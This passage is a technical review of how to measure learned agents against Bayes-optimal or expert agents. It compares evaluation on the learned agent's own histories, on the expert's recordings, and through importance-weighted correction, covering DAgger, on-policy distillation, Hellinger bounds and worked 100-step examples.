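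The problem is somewhat less severe in longer games, because an optimal agent that explores will produce some bad outcomes of its own. If each arm has failed once in a four-pull game, for example, the optimal agent has to try one of them again, and it can then see a second failure with one pull left.

### Later comparisons

Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, repeated the comparison of internal states on a wider set of tasks, but changed the source of the histories to the Bayes-optimal agent, which they called "an even more stringent condition". They tested a conventional meta-trained network and one with an added part that learned to predict the next observation and reward.

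The Bernoulli bandit is the one task the two studies share, and translation again worked better in one direction. For the recurrent layer of the conventional network, the error was 0.012 when translating into the optimal agent's states and 0.114 in the other direction. Kuo and colleagues describe this as similar to the DeepMind result. The source of data may therefore matter little for well-trained networks on simple bandits, although the studies also differed in their networks and episode lengths.

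Whether the optimal agent's data give a more stringent test depends on the fault. In one of the new tasks, one of ten arms is a target that pays 5, and the other nine pay 1. An eleventh arm pays at most 1, but the amount reveals the target. The optimal agent pulls the eleventh arm once and the target five times. The conventional network learned to pull the eleventh arm first but did not reliably use what it revealed. On the optimal agent's histories, only the second pull tests this, because from the third pull onward the history shows which arm paid 5. These histories also contain no wrong guesses, so they don't test what the network does after one. The fault still showed in the conventional network's states, which matched poorly on this task, with an error of 0.51 against 0.02 for the other network.

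In another task, the agent must decide which of two doors hides a tiger, and the tiger sometimes moves. In the hardest version, only the network with the predictive part came close to the optimal return when it played freely. But on the optimal agent's histories, the two networks' outputs were about equally close to the optimal agent's, at 0.025 and 0.021, a difference well within the variation between training runs. The weaker network may have made most of its mistakes in situations the optimal agent avoids, but Kuo and colleagues did not test this.

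Studies of pure prediction involve no choice of which agent generates the data, but an average can still hide where the errors are. *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive* (2025) tracked the divergence between transformers and the Bayes-optimal predictor at each position. The divergence began near zero, rose early in the sequence and then fell. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026), the KL divergence was about ten times higher in contexts held out of training than overall.

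*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) and *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) measured language models' regret on bandits against a different standard, always pulling the best arm, which no agent can do without knowing the payoffs in advance. In the three-pull game, even the Bayes-optimal agent falls 0.333 short of this standard, a shortfall far larger than the difference between the two learned agents.

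*Bellman Language Models* (2026) compares a language model's moves with those of a computed table in a simulated coding task with 46 reachable states. The comparison uses neither agent's visitation distribution, because it counts each state once regardless of how often either agent would visit it. When the model judged quickly, it matched the table in only 54 per cent of states but took just 10 per cent longer per task. When it reasoned first, it matched the table in 59 per cent of states and took 8 per cent longer. The table was not fully optimal, since a method that kept track of the hidden variables was faster.

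*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) measures separately how well players gather evidence and how well they use it. A player presses four buttons for between 2 and 15 rounds and then says which one is biased towards red. The optimal agent is right in 67.8 per cent of games, and the human players were right in about 61 per cent. For each player, the researchers calculated how often an ideal reasoner would have been right given that player's evidence. The optimal agent's score minus this figure is the loss from poor sampling, and this figure minus the player's actual score is the loss from poor inference. In eight models, extended reasoning cut the inference loss by an average of 10.9 percentage points but the sampling loss by only 3.0. Every model lost more from sampling than people did.

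The inference loss in that study was measured on-policy, using the agent's own evidence, and could have been different on the optimal agent's evidence. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) used evidence from both. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to imitate a Bayesian agent that always asks the most informative next question. In one task, the model questioned a simulated user and then recommended a film. A version trained only on the Bayesian agent's actions found the user's best film in 8.5 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for the Bayesian agent. Giving the model the Bayesian agent's questions and answers hardly helped. Applying ideal inference to the model's own questions and answers recovered much of the Bayesian agent's success, so the model's main fault was in how it used its evidence.

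Li and colleagues scored individual questions on the model's own histories and counted any question that tied for most informative as correct. Their teacher does not plan beyond the next answer, so it sets a standard for single questions, not whole episodes. In a word-guessing game, the trained models chose a most informative guess on only five or six out of ten turns. Even so, in the games they solved, they needed only about a quarter of an attempt more than the teacher on average.

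The larger loss came from the roughly 2 per cent of games in which the model wrongly crossed the secret word off its written list of possible words. It then repeated one guess until the game ended. The teacher's games contain no state in which the secret word has been crossed off. The model averaged 3.37 attempts and the teacher 2.29. An unsolved game counts as 40 attempts, so these few games account for roughly 0.75 of the 1.08 difference.

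## The case for using the learned agent's own data

In the word-guessing games, most of the model's shortfall came from states that never appear in the teacher's games. Researchers who favour on-policy data expect this in general. They argue that an agent in use meets the situations its own choices lead to, so it should be judged in those situations. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines about training small language models, compares learning from a teacher's data to watching a chess grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but are played in positions a novice will rarely face.

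Two separate arguments support this view. One is about how errors build up over an episode, and the other is about what an agent infers from its own past actions.

### How far errors can grow

The first argument uses a theorem by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose every step earns between 0 and 1 point, and the learned agent's action differs from the expert's at a fraction ε of the steps in the expert's data. The learned agent's regret is then at most εH².

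The proof follows the learned agent up to its first mistake. Until then it has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in the kind of situation that the expert's data contain. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ, the error rate at step t in those data. From then on the proof assumes the worst, which is that the agent loses a full point at that step and at every later one, or H − t + 1 points in all. Adding up the steps gives:

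Regret ≤ Hε₁ + (H − 1)ε₂ + … + ε_H ≤ H(ε₁ + … + ε_H) = εH²

One factor of H comes from the number of steps at which the agent can make a mistake, and the other from the number of later steps that a mistake can affect. If the only reward is a pass or fail at the end, the agent can lose at most 1 point from a mistake, and *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) shows that the bound falls to εH.

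Regret can grow this fast, as it does for the agent on the path, which never recovers from an error. If it errs once in 10,000 steps on the path, it averages 0.01 errors per 100-step episode in the optimal agent's data and 0.50 in its own. Doubling the horizon to 200 steps doubles the errors in the optimal agent's data to 0.02 and quadruples those in its own to 2.0. Ross and colleagues cite an older example by Kääriäinen, in which a system predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. If it errs 1 per cent of the time when the previous item is correct, their formula gives about 29 errors in 100 items when it relies on its own predictions.

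The theorem takes ε as given, so it does not establish how many demonstrations an agent needs. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues point out in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) that in Ross and Bagnell's worst case, one recorded episode is enough to learn the expert's behaviour perfectly. This weakens the theorem as an argument about training, but it matters less for measurement, where a researcher already has an error rate from the expert's data and wants to know how much regret that rate permits.

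### DAgger

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to train an agent on the states it actually reaches. The procedure has four steps:

1. The expert performs the task, and the researchers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The current policy performs the task, and the expert gives the action it would have taken in every state the policy reached.
3. The researchers add these labelled states to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole collection.
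4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and keep the policy that performs best in validation.

Step 2 also provides an estimate of how often the current policy disagrees with the expert on on-policy data. The policy has reached these states but has not yet trained on the expert's answers, so the estimate is the share of those answers that differ from the policy's own actions. The whole collection does not give this estimate, because earlier policies produced most of that data.

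Some versions of DAgger also let the expert choose the action at each step with probability β, which stops weak early policies from filling the data with states that later ones will avoid. Mixing in the expert's actions makes the batch less suitable for measurement. Ross and colleagues bound how far these actions can shift the visitation distribution, but the bound is informative only when β is below 1/H, which means the expert chooses fewer than one action per episode on average.

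The first of the guarantee's two parts bounds regret in terms of on-policy disagreement. If the learned agent disagrees with the expert at a fraction ε of the steps in its own data, its regret is at most uHε, where u is the recoverability parameter, the largest loss in expected return from one wrong action if the expert then takes over. This follows from the performance difference lemma because, measured by the expert's value function, the loss at each step is zero where the agents agree and at most u where they disagree.

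The second part shows that DAgger finds a policy with low on-policy disagreement. Ross and colleagues treat training as a repeated game in which each new policy receives a loss on the states it produces. For suitable loss functions, retraining on all the data collected so far brings the average loss close to ε_N, the lowest average loss that any single available policy could have achieved over all the rounds. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH, at least one policy in the series has regret of at most uHε_N plus a constant.

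The guarantee is therefore linear in H only if u does not grow with H. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) gives small examples in which the expert needs k steps to recover and DAgger's limit is of order kHε. When recovery is impossible, the limit rises to order εH², the same as for copying recordings. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) add in *How to Guide Your Learner* that the condition often fails in risky environments, where a single wrong action can do great damage. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in the worst case, querying the expert is no better than copying. Even without the condition, *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* shows that one variant of DAgger needs no more data than copying.

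These limits concern what training can achieve. A researcher can still measure disagreement on the learned agent's data when u is large, but the measurement is then less informative about regret.

As expected, agents in Ross and colleagues' experiments did better when their training data included situations they had reached themselves. In a racing game on a track that floats in space, recording more laps by a human player did not reduce the agent's falls, because the laps were all similar. DAgger, which adds data from the agent's own play, produced a policy that never fell after 15 rounds of about 1,000 data points each. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. An agent trained on the expert's games often got stuck against obstacles, a position those games did not cover, while DAgger's agents eventually learned to get free.

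The difference was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where the only output the program reused was its guess at the previous letter, which helped it read the next one. Accuracy was 83.6 per cent when the program was always given the correct previous letter in training and 85.5 per cent when it was trained with DAgger.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a failure that can happen even when the learned agent predicts the expert perfectly on the expert's data. In its simplest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so in the recordings a prize follows every choice. An agent that has learned the recordings perfectly still has no information about where the prize is, so it opens a box at random. It then predicts a prize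 with certainty and is wrong half the time, because its choice, unlike the expert's, doesn't depend on what is in the boxes and so isn't evidence about them.

They also simulate a bandit with five arms. The best arm pays out three times in four and the others once in four. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. The learned agent predicts the expert's next pull from the history and acts on the prediction.

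Suppose the history contains one pull of arm 3, which paid nothing. If the expert made that pull, the probability that arm 3 is the best is

(0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 1/3

This is higher than the initial 1/5, because the expert's choice says more in favour of the arm than the failure says against it. If the learned agent made the pull itself, the factors 0.6 and 0.1 do not belong in the calculation, and the probability is

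(0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.2 × 0.75) ≈ 0.08

After five failed pulls of arm 3 in a row, the two probabilities are 0.89 and 0.001. An agent that has learned only to predict the expert's recordings uses the first calculation no matter who pulled the arm, so its own failures make it more confident. In one of Ortega and colleagues' runs, such an agent pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although arm 1 was the best and arm 3 paid only five times. The agent settled on a wrong arm in two of its three runs. When it learned only from the payoffs and did not treat its own pulls as evidence, it was mostly pulling arm 1 by the end of all three runs.

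Under the chain rule, zero divergence on the expert's histories means identical trajectories only if both agents choose on the basis of the same history. Here the expert also knows the best arm, so its first pull pays out 55 per cent of the time and the learned agent's only 35 per cent. The environment's factors therefore differ between the two agents and don't cancel.

More recordings of the expert would not reveal the fault, because the agent's predictions on those histories are correct. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the agent act while an expert who knows the hidden fact gives the action the expert would have taken, and then training the agent on the expert's answers. This method, which they call *counterfactual teaching*, collects data much as DAgger does, but for a different reason. DAgger's advantage shrinks as the agent gets better at predicting the expert, whereas self-delusion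 remains however good the predictions are.

The argument applies only when the reference agent knows something that the learned agent does not. The Bayes-optimal agents in the DeepMind experiments chose from the history alone, so a perfect copy of one would not delude itself. The problem is also small when observations quickly reveal the hidden fact. It could plausibly affect language models, because people who write text usually know things that the text doesn't state. A model that writes down a guess may then treat it as if someone who knew had written it. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined fast-food assistant that keeps offering cheeseburgers after the customer has corrected it twice, but they did not test a language model.

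### On-policy distillation

Work on language models has mostly adopted the argument about growing errors. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, treat distillation as imitation learning with an expert that the student can query. The student writes an answer, the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token at every point in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. They tested students of 77 million to 800 million parameters with a teacher of about 3 billion. On average, the students improved 2.1 times as much as with standard distillation methods in summarisation, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic. Isolating the effect of the data source takes more controlled comparisons.

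On-policy divergence can show where a student went wrong. Thinking Machines scores each token the student generates by the student's log probability minus the teacher's, which averages to reverse KL. In one example, the student treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic and did not account for melting. The tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning received the heaviest penalties. The wrong final answer received none, because it followed predictably from the text before it.

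In Thinking Machines' main experiment, a student already trained on 400,000 teacher-written answers scored 70 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, up from 60, after about 150 steps of on-policy distillation. The company estimates that reaching 70 per cent with more teacher-written answers would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation, although this extrapolates from the earlier trend. Large developers now use the method too. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), more than ten specialised teachers gave feedback on text that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra wrote during training.

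Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, went back to the original procedure to train agents that fix problems in software projects. At each turn, either the student or the teacher is chosen at random to act, and the teacher is chosen less often as training proceeds. The teacher also gives the action it would choose at every turn, and the student trains on those choices. The table shows the percentage of 466 real software problems that each student solved.

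| Training | Source of the histories | Student with 4 billion parameters | Student with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Copying the teacher's successful episodes | Teacher | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | Student | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| DAgger | Both, with a growing share from the student | 27.3 | 29.8 |

With 466 problems, each percentage has a standard error of about 2 points. DAgger's lead over on-policy distillation is therefore modest for either student alone, but nearly the same for both.

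Li and colleagues also measured the smaller student's reverse KL from the teacher on the student's own histories. When the student copied the teacher's episodes, the divergence per token fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger it stayed near 0.10. Supporters of on-policy data would predict this, since extra training on the teacher's histories eventually made the student match the teacher less closely on its own histories. But divergence does not account for all of the difference in success. In another version, where the student began each episode and the teacher finished it, the divergence also stayed near 0.10, but the student solved only 24.5 per cent of the problems.

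The best method in this study relied only partly on the student's data. A weak student's episodes soon go wrong, and the teacher then gives advice on histories from which the student can no longer recover. After about 3,000 training samples, the smaller student solved 20 per cent of a fixed set of 100 problems with DAgger and 13 per cent with on-policy distillation.

### What on-policy data cost

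Every new agent has its own visitation distribution, so it needs fresh runs. To compare ten versions of an agent, researchers must collect ten sets of episodes and ten sets of answers from the reference agent, whereas one set of expert recordings would do for all ten. The ten scores also come from different histories, so a better score may mean that the agent chooses better or that it reaches easier situations. Running a half-trained agent can also be dangerous when it controls a car or a robot.

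The reference agent also has to supply an action in every state the learned agent reaches. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) warn in *HG-DAgger* that asking people to give driving commands while they are not fully in control can reduce safety. The commands are also likely to get worse, because the car seems to respond late. The paper's alternative is to let the person decide when to take over. Liu and colleagues consider those decisions unreliable because people vary so much in when they step in. Taking over also makes measurement harder, because the episodes no longer show what the agent would have done without intervention.

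A teacher language model is easier to query. It can score a whole answer in one pass without generating any text, and in Thinking Machines' mathematics experiment the teacher used about as much computation as the student. But some companies that sell access to their models do not reveal token probabilities, so those models cannot be teachers for on-policy distillation. DAgger can still use them because it needs only the teacher's chosen action. Both methods depend on the teacher giving good answers in situations it would never have reached itself.

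## The case for using the optimal agent's data

Researchers who prefer the optimal agent's data point out that one set of recordings can be used for every new agent, whereas on-policy data must be collected again for each one. Large collections of human driving and writing data also already exist.

A learned agent's data are harder to reuse than an optimal agent's. In *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) construct a two-step task with two candidate policies. The better policy would choose badly in a state that it rarely reaches but the worse policy reaches often. The better policy therefore scores lower on the worse policy's episodes, and common training methods can keep choosing the worse policy round after round.

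Supporters also argue that the optimal agent's choices are most reliable in the situations it normally meets. *Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two large teacher models and a 4-billion-parameter student. The teachers were consistently confident on their own solutions. They gave the tokens in the student's solutions lower probabilities than the student did, and as the solutions got longer, their predictions differed more from those they made on their own text. Wang and colleagues conclude that a teacher's guidance degrades on a student's text. The evidence is suggestive at best, because a good teacher should give low probabilities to mistakes, and any two solutions to a problem tend to diverge as they get longer.

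None of this would help much if an agent could score well on the recordings and still lose most of the reward, which the εH² theorem seems to allow. Foster and colleagues argue that this risk depends on how researchers score the recordings.

### Scoring whole episodes

*Log loss* is −log of the probability that the learned agent gives to each recorded action, summed over the episode. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, and the environment contributes the same factors to an episode's probability under every policy. The policy with the lowest log loss therefore makes the whole recorded episodes as probable as possible.

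They then compare the two agents' trajectories by their squared *Hellinger distance*:

D² = Σ ( √P⋆(trajectory) − √P(trajectory) )², summed over all possible trajectories

D² is 0 if the agents produce the same trajectories equally often and 2 if they have no trajectory in common. Unlike KL divergence, it is the same in both directions and always finite, and rare events cannot dominate it. Suppose the learned agent copies the optimal agent perfectly except in one kind of episode. This kind makes up 1 in 1,000 of the optimal agent's episodes, and the learned agent would reproduce it with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. It adds 1 to the forward KL but only 0.001 to D².

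The main theorem assumes that the total reward of an episode always lies between 0 and R. If the optimal agent is deterministic, meaning that it takes one fixed action in each situation, then for any learned agent:

Regret ≤ 4R × D²

The horizon H does not appear explicitly, but R can depend on it. R is 1 for a task graded pass or fail at the end, and H for a task that gives up to 1 point per step.

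A second result concerns how small D² becomes through training. It requires *realizability*, which means that the set of policies the learner chooses from includes the expert's own. If the set contains |Π| policies and the learner picks the one with the lowest log loss on n recorded episodes, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

With a million policies, 1,000 recordings and δ = 0.05, D² is at most 0.034, so regret is at most 13 per cent of R, whether the episodes last 10 steps or 10,000. The bound stays the same fraction of R only if the learner uses related rules at all steps, as a neural network does. If it has to choose a separate rule for each step, log |Π| grows with H, and with 1 point per step the bound on regret again grows with the square of H.

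Realizability also matters. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the set contains only a close approximation to the expert, the policy with the lowest log loss can be worse than that approximation by a factor that grows with H. In the experiments in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026), copying the teacher's answers was enough for a student to match the teacher when the student could represent it. Measuring an existing agent requires only the inequality for regret, which holds without realizability and for any training method.

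The guarantee is weaker when the expert chooses at random, because the limit on regret then includes an extra term, √(6σ²D²), where σ² is the average squared advantage of the expert's own actions, summed over the episode. If D² is 0.01, this term can reach about 12 per cent of R, compared with 4 per cent for the whole limit with a deterministic expert. However, an optimal agent randomises only between equally good actions, so σ² and the extra term are both zero. The term matters for human experts and teacher models, whose choices in the same situation vary in quality.

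### Why the older bound still holds

The εH² theorem uses a per-step error rate, which does not capture how the errors are distributed across episodes. Two agents could each err at 1 per cent of the steps in the optimal agent's 100-step episodes, one by being wrong at every step of 1 episode in 100 and the other by being wrong at exactly one step of every episode. The theorem limits both to a regret of 100 points. But the agent with clustered errors departs from the optimal agent in only 1 per cent of episodes, so on average it can lose at most 1 point.

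The older analysis of how much data an agent needs to learn by copying combined two worst cases that cannot occur together. An agent that fits all its recordings has the highest possible per-step error rate only if its remaining errors cluster in a few episodes, but a given per-step error rate causes the most regret only if the errors are spread over many episodes. Foster and colleagues avoid the extra factor of H by working with whole episodes. They add that training on the per-step error rate gives a similar guarantee if the agent fits every recording perfectly, but even a small misfit can bring the factor back. With log loss, a small misfit adds only a small amount to the limit on regret.

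### The 100-step path again

For a deterministic optimal agent, a researcher can replace the Hellinger distance with a simpler quantity from the same proof, the chance that the two agents disagree at least once in an episode. Foster and colleagues prove that this chance is the same whichever agent generates the histories, because both agents take the same actions until they first disagree. They also prove that regret is at most R times this chance, since a disagreement can lose at most the whole reward.

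On the path, the learned agent gives each recorded action a probability of 0.99, whose logarithm is −0.01005. These logarithms sum to −1.005 over 100 steps. The exponential of that sum, 0.99¹⁰⁰ or about 0.37, is exactly the probability that the learned agent never leaves the path. It leaves in 63 per cent of episodes, so its regret is at most 63 of the 100 points. The two data sources gave different error counts, 1 and 37, but they give the same fraction of episodes with an error, 0.63.

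The same data give a tighter limit on the agent's loss when each step earns between 0 and 1 point. Multiplying the probabilities through step t gives a 0.99^t chance that the agent has made no error so far, so its average loss at that step is at most 1 − 0.99^t points. Summed over all steps, these limits come to 37.2 points.

| Quantity from the optimal agent's data | Value | Limit on regret, out of 100 points |
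|---|---|---|
| Per-step error rate | 0.01 | 100 |
| Forward KL between trajectories | 1.005 | 71 |
| Chance of at least one error in the episode | 0.63 | 63 |
| Chance of an error by step t, summed over the steps | 37.2 | 37 |

The main theorem's bound on regret is too loose to help here. D² is 0.79 on the path, so the bound, 4R × D², is 316 points, more than three times the points available in the task. Its constant is good enough to show how regret grows with the horizon, but the simpler quantity is better for measuring one agent.

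In most tasks the environment is partly random, so the recordings differ. The researcher multiplies the probabilities within each recording and averages the products. Each product lies between 0 and 1, so 400 recordings give a standard error of at most 0.025. Averaging the log losses first and then taking the exponential can give a much lower figure. For the agent that fails to copy 1 episode in 1,000, this second method gives 0.37, although the true chance of agreement throughout an episode is 0.999.

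The method fails if the reference agent chooses at random, because even a perfect copy will often make a different random choice. Two identical agents that each toss a fair coin at ten junctions will agree at all ten in only one of 1,024 episodes on average.

### What the recordings leave out

The optimal agent's data cannot show what the learned agent does after it leaves the optimal path. All three learned agents from the original example therefore get the same values in every row of the table, although their regrets are about 1, 8 and 37 points. The limit of 37 is based on the worst possible outcome after the first error, so it is exact for the agent that never recovers.

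How much this matters depends on the task. If the agent passes only by taking all 100 steps correctly, its behaviour after an error is irrelevant, and its regret is exactly 0.63 of a pass. At the other extreme, Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but the agent can repair any mistake at the second step. Copying the first action well requires very many recordings. DAgger learns the repair from a few episodes and reaches zero regret without doing so. An agent's trajectories can therefore be far from the expert's without any loss of reward.

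The recordings must also come from the agent that serves as the standard. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert whose actions are sometimes replaced by noise. Once noise affects more than about one step per episode, the number of recordings needed to match the noise-free expert grows exponentially with the horizon. If noise affects 10 per cent of steps, only about 1 in 38,000 recordings of 100 steps is free of it. Noise would also spoil the measurement, because an agent that follows the path perfectly gives every wrong action a probability of zero and so would seem to disagree with the expert in nearly every episode.

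Recordings of a reliable teacher may be enough even for reverse KL, which researchers usually measure on the learned agent's data. In work on reverse KL, Liu and colleagues prove that a student can learn from the teacher's episodes at the best possible rate, even if it sees only the teacher's probability for each recorded action. Learning from the student's own episodes can take far more data if the teacher gives only its probability for the action the student chose, because a low probability shows that the choice was poor but not which action the teacher would have preferred. A recorded action shows this directly. The proof assumes that no student is vastly more likely than the teacher to produce any given episode. This assumption fails for a deterministic optimal agent if the student can make any errors, and for other teachers the constants in the guarantee may grow with the horizon.

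### Long episodes

The main objection to the trajectory-level limit is that small losses per step still add up. On a path of 1,000 steps, an agent that errs 1 per cent of the time has only a 0.00004 chance of making no errors, so the limit based on that chance is a loss of nearly all 1,000 points. An agent that recovers from each error at once would lose about 10 points. The error rate would have to be below about 1 in 9,500 to keep the chance of leaving the path below 10 per cent.

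This is consistent with the result about training. For a fixed number of recordings, that result limits the distance between whole episodes, so as episodes get longer, the agent must either make fewer errors per step or concentrate them in fewer episodes. That limit does not apply to an already trained agent whose error rate stays the same in longer episodes.

The problem is serious for language models because they write long answers. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a paper on estimating one model's quality from another's logs, gives a typical length of 100 to 500 tokens. At that length, a KL divergence of only 0.03 per token adds up to 3 to 15 per answer, which leaves almost no overlap between the answers the two models are likely to write.

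*The Coverage Principle* (2025), by Chen, Huang, Foster, Block and colleagues, makes a similar criticism of forward KL. In a graph-reasoning task, the trained models' forward KL grew in proportion to answer length, although the models could still find good answers. The paper proposes keeping the source's data but replacing KL with a *coverage profile*, the share of the source's answers that the learned model is at least N times less likely to write than the source is. In the paper's experiments, this share did not grow with answer length, and when N was large it predicted better than KL whether at least one of N attempts would succeed.

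Coverage is useful for someone who can run the agent many times and keep the best result, but it does not limit the regret of a single run. On the 100-step path, the optimal agent is only 2.7 times as likely as the learned agent to produce the perfect episode, so the learned agent's coverage profile is zero for any N of 3 or more. Ten attempts include at least one perfect episode 99 per cent of the time, but the agent that never recovers loses an average of 37 points per attempt.

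## The case for using either source and correcting for the difference

Researchers often have plenty of episodes from one agent but want an average over the other agent's episodes. Collecting those episodes can be difficult. Trying an unproven treatment policy on patients may be unethical, and running a new language-model agent on real websites costs money and can do irreversible damage. *Off-policy evaluation* is the field that tries to estimate the average from the episodes researchers already have. Most of its methods estimate an agent's expected return, but they can also estimate a divergence if a researcher replaces the reward at each step with the distance between the two agents' choices.

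### Weighting whole episodes

Write π_data for the policy that generated the episodes and π_target for the policy whose average the researcher wants. The importance weight of an episode is its probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the data policy. The environment's factors cancel, as they do in the chain rule, which leaves:

w = ∏ₜ π_target(aₜ | hₜ) / π_data(aₜ | hₜ)

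The researcher multiplies the total reward or total distance of each recorded episode by w = P_target/P_data and averages the products. This method, *importance sampling*, gives the right answer on average because an episode that occurs with probability P_data and is weighted by w contributes as much as it would if it occurred with probability P_target.

The calculation requires *overlap*, meaning the data policy can produce everything the target policy can produce. An episode that the data policy never produces is missing from the data, so no weight can be applied to it. The researcher also needs both policies' probabilities for the recorded actions. As *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) points out, standard methods also assume that the recorded context accounts for everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. This assumption fails in Ortega and colleagues' bandit because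 the expert knows which arm is best.

If the conditions hold, the estimate has no bias, but its variance can be enormous. A common measure of the damage is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size equals the number of episodes when all the weights are equal, and it is close to 1 when one weight is far larger than the rest. Weights spread out quickly in long episodes because each is a product with one factor per step. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (Xie, Ma and Wang, 2019) works through a case in which the steps are independent. The logarithm of the weight is then roughly normal, and the variance of the weight is about exp(H × V) − 1, where H is the number of steps and V is the variance of the logarithm of one step's ratio. If V is 0.1, 10,000 episodes of 10 steps are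 worth about 3,700 unweighted ones, and 10,000 episodes of 100 steps are worth less than one. Researchers call this growth in variance with episode length the *curse of horizon*.

### The 100-step path in both directions

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 of the optimal agent's episodes on the 100-step path and wants the average over the learned agent's episodes. Every recorded episode is perfect. The learned agent errs at 1 per cent of steps while on the path, so it produces a perfect episode with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, and each recorded episode gets a weight of about 0.37.

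With full overlap the weights would average 1, because the target policy's probabilities add up to 1. The average of 0.37 is a sign that overlap is incomplete. It is the share of the learned agent's episodes that the optimal agent could have produced. The other 63 per cent contain an error and never appear in the data. The agent that never recovers makes 37.2 errors, and the weighted count of 0.37 × 1 = 0.37 is further from that figure than the unweighted count of 1.

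The estimate of reverse KL fails more visibly. The researcher computes it from the optimal agent's episodes by averaging w × log w, which here gives 0.37 × (−1.005) = −0.37. A KL divergence cannot be negative, and the true value here is infinite.

The learned agent's data can serve for both averages. It gives the 37.2 errors directly. To get the average over the optimal agent's histories, the researcher weights each perfect episode by 1/0.366, or 2.73, and all others by zero. About 3,660 of 10,000 episodes are perfect, and the weighted count comes to 1.00 with a standard error of 0.013. This works because an agent that makes occasional mistakes also produces perfect episodes. Data from a deterministic optimal agent can't be reweighted to give the learned agent's average, because it contains no mistakes.

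This works only while perfect episodes are reasonably common. If the learned agent errs at 10 per cent of steps, about one episode in 38,000 is perfect, so a dataset of 10,000 episodes contains an average of 0.27 perfect episodes. In about 77 per cent of such datasets, every weight is zero. In most of the others, a single episode has a weight of 37,649, and the optimal agent's estimated return is 376 points in a task with a maximum of 100. The estimates average out to the right answer over many datasets, but the researcher has only one dataset.

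| 10,000 episodes | Optimal agent's data, weighted towards the learned agent | Learned agent's data, weighted towards the optimal agent, 1% error rate | The same, 10% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight | 0.37 | about 1 | usually 0, otherwise 3.8 or more |
| Effective sample size | 10,000 | about 3,660 | usually none, otherwise 1 or 2 |
| Estimated errors per episode | 0.37 | about 1 | usually 0, otherwise 38 or more |
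| True errors per episode | 37.2 | 1 | 10 |

In theory, either of two language models can produce any answer the other can, since each gives every token some probability. But answers typical of one model may be so improbable for the other that no real dataset from the other contains any. The true average weight is still 1, but it depends on rare episodes with huge weights, so the average in an actual dataset is usually below 1.

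### Reducing the noise in the weights

A whole-episode weight contains more noise than necessary. An agent's action at step 80 cannot change the history at step 20, so the later ratios add only noise to the distance at step 20. In 2000 Precup and colleagues proposed *per-decision* weights, which leave the later ratios out. Write wₜ for the product of the ratios up to and including step t, with w₀ = 1. Then:

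D = Σₜ E_data[ wₜ₋₁ × d(hₜ) ]

For a return, the weight on the reward at step t is wₜ, because the reward also depends on the action at that step. The method is still unbiased, provided the same overlap as before holds up to each step.

After correction, the optimal agent's data give an estimate of 0.63 errors for the learned agent. This is exactly the number it makes while still on the path, and it leaves out the 36.6 errors made afterwards. The same data give a return of 62.8 points for all three learned agents, which is correct only for the one that never recovers. In the opposite direction, using the learned agent's data to evaluate the optimal agent, a 10 per cent error rate leaves about 52 of 10,000 episodes free of errors after 50 steps, and the expected number is below one after 88 steps.

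*Self-normalised* weights divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes:

estimate = Σ w × f / Σ w, where f is the total reward or distance of an episode

Normalising the weights introduces a small bias, which disappears as the data grow if there is overlap. It also keeps the estimate within the range of the recorded values. With a 10 per cent error rate and one perfect episode, the optimal agent's estimated return is 100 instead of 376. But normalising also removes the sign that something is wrong. When all the weights are 0.37, they cancel, and the researcher gets the unweighted count of 1 error.

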